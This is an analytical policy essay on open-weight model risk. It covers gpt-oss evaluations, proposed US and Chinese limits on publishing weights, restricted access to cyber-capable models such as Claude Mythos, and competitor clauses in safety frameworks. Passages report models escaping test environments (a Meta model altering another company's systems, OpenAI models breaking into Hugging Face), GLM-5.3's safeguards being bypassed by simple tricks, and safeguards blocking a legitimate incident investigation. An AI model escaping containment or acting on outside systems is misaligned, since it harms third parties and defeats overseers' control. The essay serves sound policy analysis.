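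The comparison also holds only for the summer of 2025. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI then reported that, because of their progress, gpt-oss did not move the frontier significantly. An earlier release would have added more. The timing also supports the argument from replaceability, since two other developers had already published comparable models. If those developers were going to keep improving their models, a comparison with what was available in August overstates how much gpt-oss added in the long run. The comparison would understate the effect if later developers built on gpt-oss or used it as their own baseline, which is why Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

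### Which claims the evidence supports

The claim that "equivalent models already exist" was fair for most of the biology capabilities OpenAI measured. Open models that were already public could give nearly the same long answers about biological threats and nearly the same help with published laboratory procedures. The claim is weaker for practical laboratory knowledge, which TroubleshootingBench measures with questions drawn from procedures that are not available online. This was the test on which gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open models. Experts still did better than gpt-oss, so the extra ability may have been of little use to an attacker, but none of the other open models tested had it.

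OpenAI did not test the claim for cybersecurity, because it compared gpt-oss only with o3. People could already use o3, which refused just 0.7% of the test questions, but only under OpenAI's supervision. The case for release therefore rested on how little gpt-oss could do in absolute terms. That was a good reason in August 2025, but it's a different one, and it wouldn't support releasing a more capable model, even one with many equivalents. Wallace and colleagues expected that small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

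Outsiders also have trouble checking the claim that gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI consulted METR, SecureBio and another outside expert on its method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. When METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological tests but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance, which shows that a person can support a release without accepting that it adds no risk.

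In the version of their study for a 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This is a reasonable inference about misuse by well-funded attackers, but the scores alone do not establish it. It also does not cover the model's value to competitors, and the study did not test whether lower running costs would attract more attackers.

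Most developers of open models have weaker evidence than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, which Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) wrote for the research organization RAND, reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none. The researchers argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones.

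Part of the difficulty is that there is still no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues note. Testing is also expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains that tests involving fine-tuning take so much computing that researchers struggle to run them on large numbers of models. Mowshowitz puts the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, and OpenAI imagined an attacker whose budget was also in the millions. A small developer could hardly afford to simulate such an attacker before every release, let alone give every rival model the same training. A government institute could run the comparison once and publish the scores, but it would have to repeat the work whenever a stronger open model appeared.

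## Restricting open-weight models when earlier ones cannot be recalled

OpenAI's tests informed a decision about its own model, but in 2026 the American and Chinese governments were considering limits on open-weight models in general, including ones not yet trained. The dispute intensified in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that one independent index ranked K3 third among all models, open or closed. A White House official accused Moonshot of covertly *distilling* American models (training on their output), and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Govrin writes in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model yet released.

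American technology companies feared a ban on open-weight models. According to *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post that supports open weights, more than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter defending them. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

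Opponents of a ban often argued from irreversibility. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He concluded that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would still download the files.

### The last model and the next one

Peng is right about existing models, since copies of K3 will stay on private disks whatever governments decide. Some people go further and conclude that limits on the next model are pointless, but this follows only if that model would be no more capable, no cheaper to run and no easier to misuse than those already public.

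K3 did not meet that condition. Uren describes it as apparently a significant advance over the open models that Chinese companies had released in April. The day before K3's release, the claim that it was too late to restrict open models was true of the April models but not of K3. Once K3 was released, the claim became true of K3 too, though possibly not of its successor.

Stopping the next release could also make earlier ones less dangerous over time. As programmers use newer tools to fix their code, a public model will find fewer flaws in it, though attackers with newer tools could still find others. This doesn't hold for every threat. If a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, they stay useful for as long as the pathogen can infect people.

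American law once treated existing open models as a baseline. In January 2025 the government issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption was sensible marginal-risk reasoning, since a foreign rival gains little from a closed model's weights if it can download a better model.

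The rule also exempted every open-weight model, even those stronger than any model already public. It therefore didn't cover the releases that would add most to what the public could do, and each of those releases would also have freed additional closed models from control. The rule is now defunct, according to the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### What waiting is worth

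In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed irreversible decisions, using the development of wild land as their case. Claude Henry independently published a similar result that year. They showed that if people will learn more later, comparing the expected benefits and costs of acting now makes an irreversible step look better than it is. The comparison leaves out option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information, which the step destroys. The result holds even for people who don't dislike risk.

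Suppose that a developer can publish a model's weights now, and that publication would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it will cause 200 units of harm. The developer could instead wait for one period, learn for certain whether the model is safe, and publish it only if it is:

release now = 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 200) = 0

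wait one period = 0.9 × 10 = 9

Publishing now is worth no more than never publishing. Waiting costs the first period's benefit but avoids the harm, so it is worth 9.

All of that value comes from what the developer learns while waiting. If it learned nothing, it would face the same 10% chance of harm with only one period of benefit left, and publishing would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. A pause without testing is therefore no better than refusing to publish.

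Waiting is also the wrong choice when the chance of harm is low enough. If that chance is 2%, publishing now is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and waiting is worth 9.8. The two options are worth the same when the chance is about 5%.

While it waits, the developer can offer access to the model through its own servers and withdraw that access if something goes wrong. If this brought 6 units of benefit in the first period, waiting to publish the weights would be worth 15 units, minus any harm users did before the developer intervened.

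Meta began selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, on July 9. On August 5 it disclosed that an outside tester's mistake during a security test had let the model reach the internet, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta learned of the problem while it could still change its plan to publish the weights of a newer version.

Now suppose that another developer will irrevocably publish a full substitute today. The expected harm of 20 will then exist whatever the first developer does. If the first developer's model would still bring its users 10 units a period, publishing now is worth 20 − 20 = 0, while waiting is worth 10 − 20 = −10. If the substitute would serve those users equally well, the first developer's choice changes nothing. In both cases, the argument for waiting fails because waiting no longer avoids the harm.

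A substitute has less effect on the case for waiting if it might not appear or would do less harm. Assume again that the first developer's users would still benefit from its model. If the chance of a full substitute is 25%, waiting is worth (0.75 × 9) − (0.25 × 10) = 4.25, which is still better than publishing now. Publishing becomes better once that chance exceeds about 47%. If a substitute is certain to appear but could do only 50 units of harm instead of 200, waiting is worth 9 − (0.1 × 50) = 4. A developer who says "somebody else will publish one" therefore has to show that the other model is both likely to appear and nearly as dangerous.

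### How complete is the substitute?

American opponents of restrictions usually assume that Chinese models would replace American ones. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that ending American open models would move users to Chinese models without slowing China, although controls may buy time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls an American ban a big mistake because Chinese models would spread further and might be more dangerous.

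The assumption is reasonable for many American models. Hedlin names four Chinese models (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8) among the most capable open ones in September 2026. An American company that wants to publish a weaker model can fairly say that withholding it would do little to hinder an attacker, though a smaller model might still be easier to run.

The assumption that attackers could get the same abilities from a Chinese model is a poor one for the strongest American models, which are closed. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of its best model, attackers would gain abilities that they could not get from a Chinese model for several months. So the argument can justify publishing a middling American model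 but not a better one.

The assumption also requires Chinese companies to keep publishing model weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the Chinese government can certainly stop them, and infers from its inaction that it did not consider K3 or the other recent releases an unacceptable risk. He argues that China benefits from openness because foreign developers build on Chinese technology and may buy Chinese cloud services, while startups attract investors and talent. Publishing also helps companies that have too few chips to serve many users themselves.

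Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change it. Uren expects the government to lose patience as the models improve, and suspects that frequent releases of highly capable open models are coming to an end. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

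Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that Chinese companies will publish the next dangerous model, but publication is not close enough to certain for American officials to treat it as inevitable. People who say that American restrictions are useless because China leads in open models are also implying that Chinese restrictions would be very effective. If most of the strongest open models are Chinese, no American company is ready to replace them, and a Chinese limit on the next generation would remove most of the supply.

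### What governments can still reach

In June the American government showed how much more control it has over closed models than over open ones. Khawam writes that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the controls on access to such models unprecedented. By July 6 the department had withdrawn the order, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's weekly trade bulletin (2026), and Anthropic could switch the models back on. An order to Moonshot could not have shut off K3 in this way once its weights were public.

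Governments can still act against the companies that distribute and run open models. In Tech Policy Press, the Georgetown scholar Mark MacCarthy notes that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American ban would bind all of them. He expects it to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls, but it also says that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

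MacCarthy admits that American law can't easily reach servers and customers abroad. As a remedy, he proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, with a channel for communicating about incidents.

Hardware is another point of control, at least for the largest models. Merely holding K3's weights would take at least 18 chips of 80 gigabytes each, even at half a byte per parameter, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs only one. Webster writes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A government that restricts the sale or rental of chips therefore affects what people can do with weights they already have. On November 16, as CNAS notes, the Commerce Department issued an interim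 rule on remote access by Chinese companies, which matters because a company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to use them over the internet. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

Chip controls do much less to limit small models. Some open models run on personal devices, and developers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable. If a government relies on chip controls to contain this year's largest model, a much smaller one may be able to do the same things in a year or two.

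Restrictions on hosting also affect defenders. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Uren recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran the open Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, which kept its sensitive data in-house, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An American ban on GLM 5.2 would presumably have stopped Hugging Face from using it, but might not have stopped a criminal.

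This supports part of Peng's argument. A ban on a model that is already public takes it away from law-abiding users first, and the government has to show that the ban would deter more harm by attackers than those users would have prevented with the model. That could well be true of a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons, since few defenders need one. It is harder to show for a model that is good at analyzing cyberattacks. A rule that prevents publication is different because it keeps the model from attackers too.

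In *Where the Weight Lies*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The US government can forbid American developers to publish weights and American hosts to distribute them, but it can't forbid Moonshot to upload its weights in China. A US ban would also face a constitutional objection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also at Lawfare, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

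### Proposals short of a ban

MacCarthy's main complaint is that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He finds it absurd that Meta might test the closed Muse Spark 1.1 rigorously but skip the tests for the next version because it plans to publish the weights. The option-value example supports him, since testing helps a developer most before a step it can't reverse. The size of the gap is uncertain. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the review covered.

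MacCarthy answers the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards by arguing that they can do the same to closed models, for instance by fine-tuning. This is a weak reply, because a closed model's maker can watch for such attempts and end the customer's access. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model is harmless without safeguards, it is safe to publish, and otherwise the developer learns of the danger before release. MacCarthy also thinks a review needs a ban on models that fail it, since a bad result would otherwise have no consequences.

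In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the choice between open and closed and propose releasing models in tiers, based on how safe their developers have shown them to be. In a later opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they treat each new open-weight model as another experiment that nobody controls. On that view, good outcomes from earlier releases are some evidence about a similar model but much weaker evidence about a more capable one.

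In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed giving the leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that other developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and unpredictable.

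Making each release conditional on evaluation preserves the option to wait, but a schedule makes that option harder to use. Companies that have built products around a promised release will press for it to go ahead, and an evaluator with doubts will find it hard to delay an entire industry's plans. The danger would be smaller if each scheduled release were an older model that customers had already used for a year on the developer's servers.

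Hedlin wants the United States to compete by making safer open models, and proposes three ways to pay for them. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet specified performance and safety standards. Federal agencies would prefer such models when they need to customize a model or run it in-house. The leading developers of closed models would sell the right to distill them.

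Safer American models would help ordinary users, who mostly want something cheap and good, but would do less to stop attackers, who can choose whichever public model is easiest to misuse. Hedlin's plan would reduce that danger mainly if Chinese developers adopted the American safety methods, or if they lost so much business that they released fewer models. He hopes they will adopt the methods, and compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two countries would agree on limits more easily if both had strong open models, because each would then be giving up something comparable.

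Opponents of restrictions also cite benefits of open weights other than safety. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight development the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. That is a reason to keep restrictions narrow, but it doesn't show that they would fail to reduce harm. A test that blocked only the most dangerous models would leave most American developers free to publish their weights.

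### What China proposed in October

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that treats past and future releases differently. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026) would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

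*Beijing's Turn* (2026), from the small news site Token Runner, translates the draft's thresholds. By its account, the restricted category covers any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations when the company exports it. K3 is above the parameter threshold, but its published weights are outside the controls, which would apply to a new model of the same size.

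The ministry does not plan to stop open releases for now. Xie and Huang (2026), who reported its explanation for the state news agency Xinhua, write that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licenses almost as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without an export license. But a company would need a license to install such a model on a foreign customer's own servers. Deployment abroad would get an automatic license only where the risk was relatively controllable, such as on the company's own cloud.

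If irreversibility were the only concern, this would be backwards, because a company that installs a model for one customer knows who has it and can set terms, while a company that publishes the weights gives them to everybody permanently. The ministry has other aims, including supporting open-source development, and it may consider current models safe enough to publish. It also proposes to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to require licenses for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It is unclear how officials would apply those rules to a general-purpose model that can do both.

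Part of the policy is already in force. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials can learn of a planned release through registration while they can still object, although registration is not a license.

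Public comments on the draft closed on November 15. Token Runner had found no final version by October 28. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what the draft means for AI sovereignty, which matters to countries and companies that depend on Chinese models they can run themselves. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so. If the ministry adopts the draft, it could later stop granting automatic licenses for the most capable models. Those models would then stay unpublished, though anyone could still download K3.

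## Claude Mythos: withholding a capability that others will soon have

A company that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses the model and give more people access later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models before long and took this as a reason to hurry, because defenders could use the model to fix their software before attackers had anything like it. People who make inevitability arguments usually treat such a forecast as a reason not to hold back.

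Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of April 7, names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from everyone else because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because there were not yet safeguards to block its most dangerous uses.

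Anthropic then widened access in stages. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it announced Fable 5, a version for the general public, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity work that could help both attackers and defenders. In August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not give the model instructions. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for direct access.

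The restriction is still in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available only to vetted organizations, although the public can use the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. So Anthropic withheld the model's general abilities for about two months and has withheld its full cyber abilities for eight months.

### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

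Progress was slower on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Across all severities, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

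These are early figures, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker, public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Users are protected only after someone fixes a flaw and they install the fix, so in June Anthropic said it would shift its support from discovery toward repair.

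OpenAI makes the same argument from urgency in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026), which describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes some of the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, the Red model completed 95% and the Blue model 2%. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, so most approved defenders will still meet refusals when they make advanced requests.

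Both individuals and organizations can apply to Daybreak. When OpenAI launched the program, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's approach, though still carefully restricted. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives criminals more accounts to steal or obtain by lying. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, and, since September, has required individual users to have hardware security keys.

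### How long the lead lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The date when somebody publishes the weights of such a model matters more to defenders, because attackers can then use the model without supervision.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models were behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* According to AISI, the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, it did about as well as closed models from February, which puts it four months behind. AISI also tested models on simulated break-ins. In one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from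 November 2025, almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

The research group Epoch AI rates models' cyber ability on a single scale. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as high on this scale as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

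In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about machine learning, compared open and closed models on an index of general ability. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

Raschka and AISI have both assessed Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their results show why the estimates differ. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the model was 64 days behind closed models by Raschka's measure. On simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is a lag of about five months. Raschka's index covers general ability and counts only closed models that the public can use,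 which excludes Mythos. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison and the kind of test. Raschka's figure rose from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and only 4 to 6 months on public ones. A likely reason is that developers can train for tests they have seen.

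Open models can be less far behind on cyber than they are overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched a closed model from February 2026 on cyber but only one from December 2025 overall. A hospital deciding how quickly to patch its systems should plan for the shorter estimates of the cyber lag, since it loses little by finishing early and could lose a great deal by finishing late.

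The first lead was short. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai initially held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. Even a rival's release date is therefore partly a choice, but the weights were public by late September. On September 29, less than six months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capabilities.

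Some commentators predicted this and thought it settled the argument. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The newsletter interprets the warning to mean that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious people, and it agrees. If that is true, restriction can't last, but the months of restriction may still have been useful, and the agencies themselves concluded that organizations should get ready.

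### What six months are worth

Suppose that once anybody can use a dangerous capability, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% every month. Over six months the chance is

1 − 0.995⁶ ≈ 3%

Suppose also that a new defense will end the danger two years from now. If the capability becomes public today, the total risk is 1 − 0.995²⁴, or 11.3%. If it becomes public in six months, only 18 months of exposure remain and the risk is 8.6%, almost three percentage points lower. If nothing ever ends the danger, the same delay lowers the chance of catastrophe within twenty years only from about 70% to 69%.

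This calculation assumes that every month is equally dangerous. The danger might instead come mostly in the first months after release, when attackers are trying the capability on unprepared targets. If those months carry a 3% risk whenever the release happens, and later months carry almost none, then a six-month delay only postpones the risk unless defenses improve in the meantime. If defenders use the time to cut the risk to 1%, the delay lowers it by two percentage points.

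Most of the danger from software flaws comes in the first months after attackers get a new model, which lets them search for flaws that people have missed for years. They can't use a flaw against a computer once its owner has installed the fix. If a company's programs contain 1,000 serious flaws that a Mythos-class model could find, and it fixes 100 a month during a six-month head start, 400 remain when attackers get such a model. If it fixes none, the delay achieves nothing. So the 75 repairs in May are perhaps a better measure of the value of Anthropic's restriction than the 10,000 discoveries.

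Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the change to the code shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. This makes it more valuable to fix flaws early. When Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in the spring, GLM-5.3 did not exist, and users had months to update before it did.

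The monthly risk describes biological threats better, since nobody can protect a population from a pathogen with a software update. Very few people want to start a pandemic, so one of them might try in the tenth month as easily as in the first. Each month without public access then removes some risk, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Preparation would still help, for instance if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers better, but six months is a short time to build such defenses. Anthropic also restricts Mythos 5.2 on biological grounds, and life scientists have to apply to use its advanced capabilities.

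Whichever description fits, Anthropic can delay the danger only until someone else releases an equally capable model. If that takes five months, its restraint prevents at most five months of exposure, or about 2.5% at the monthly rate above. After that, keeping the same capability from ordinary defenders protects very few people. Anthropic's later decisions are roughly consistent with this. It opened applications for Mythos 5.1 a week after it reported on GLM-5.3, although it had already said in June that it intended to give many more organizations this kind of access. It can still argue for restricting Mythos 5.2, which is more capable than the versions that open models have matched, but only until open models match that one too.

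### The PHP flaws

People who doubt the value of a head start often say that attackers will find the flaws anyway. The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, are a useful test of this claim. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers found the two critical flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and that PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on October 21.

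Word of the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by October 26, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

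Attackers probably could have found these flaws eventually, since capable open models were already public. But as far as anyone has reported, defenders found them first, and website owners who updated promptly fixed them before any large attack. Deciding in September that audits were pointless because attackers would find everything anyway would have meant giving up that head start. The leak shortened the head start, and some sites had to turn visitors away to make up for the lost time.

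The case is limited evidence because five days is a short period, skilled intruders try to stay hidden, and some owners take years to update. It also supports AI-assisted auditing more than model restrictions, because the researchers did not need Mythos to find the flaws.

The argument that "attackers will find it anyway" also depends on attackers looking. In September, Sanabria (2026) saw no increase in attacks using *zero-days*, flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*. His best guess was that criminals were doing well enough with years-old flaws, though he expected them to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job. If he is right, many victims would gain more from installing old fixes than from the discovery of new flaws.

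Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered the danger after October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He reports that people had begun to speak of "Black October" after critical flaws were found in PHP, GitLab and other software. He guessed that more people and money were now going into repairs, and he took reports that emergency responders were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. He also expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

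### Defenders without access

The main objection to selective access is that it lets two AI companies decide who can defend themselves well. Axios notes that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller competitor without Mythos could not catch up just by hiring good people.

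Anthropic has a reasonable answer for software that many people share, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes an operating system, its customers benefit without having access to the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital may also depend on programs that its own staff wrote, and no partner will fix those. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June about 200 organizations had them, at most one for every thousand that would need them.

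Releasing the full model to everyone in April would have helped these defenders, but it would have helped attackers sooner. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it and writes an exploit, whereas maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious one, and users then had to install the patch. So there was a good case for letting some defenders start first, even though the choice of defenders was unfair to others. That case weakens as the most widely used software is patched and more of the remaining flaws are in systems whose owners have no access to the model.

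Safeguards can also hinder defenders in an emergency, as they did when Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate its July break-in. A company may avoid this problem by applying for access in advance, but many will not think to apply until after an attack.

Both developers have tried to reach more defenders. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access along with training and technical help. These offers help small organizations that couldn't otherwise pay, but they also bring the developers customers, and the developers still decide who qualifies. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of private and public organizations might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could choose among defenders without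 having a product to sell them. In December Anthropic was still running its own verification programs.

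## Safety policies that let a company match a weaker competitor

The case for restricting Mythos 5.2 lasts only until somebody else offers an equally capable model to everyone. Several AI companies have written similar reasoning into their safety frameworks, in clauses that let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. It counted thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

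### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed conditions. They apply when another developer builds or releases a model at the High level of capability, or at Critical, the level above it, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax the safeguards it requires against that type of risk, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this happened.
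2. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

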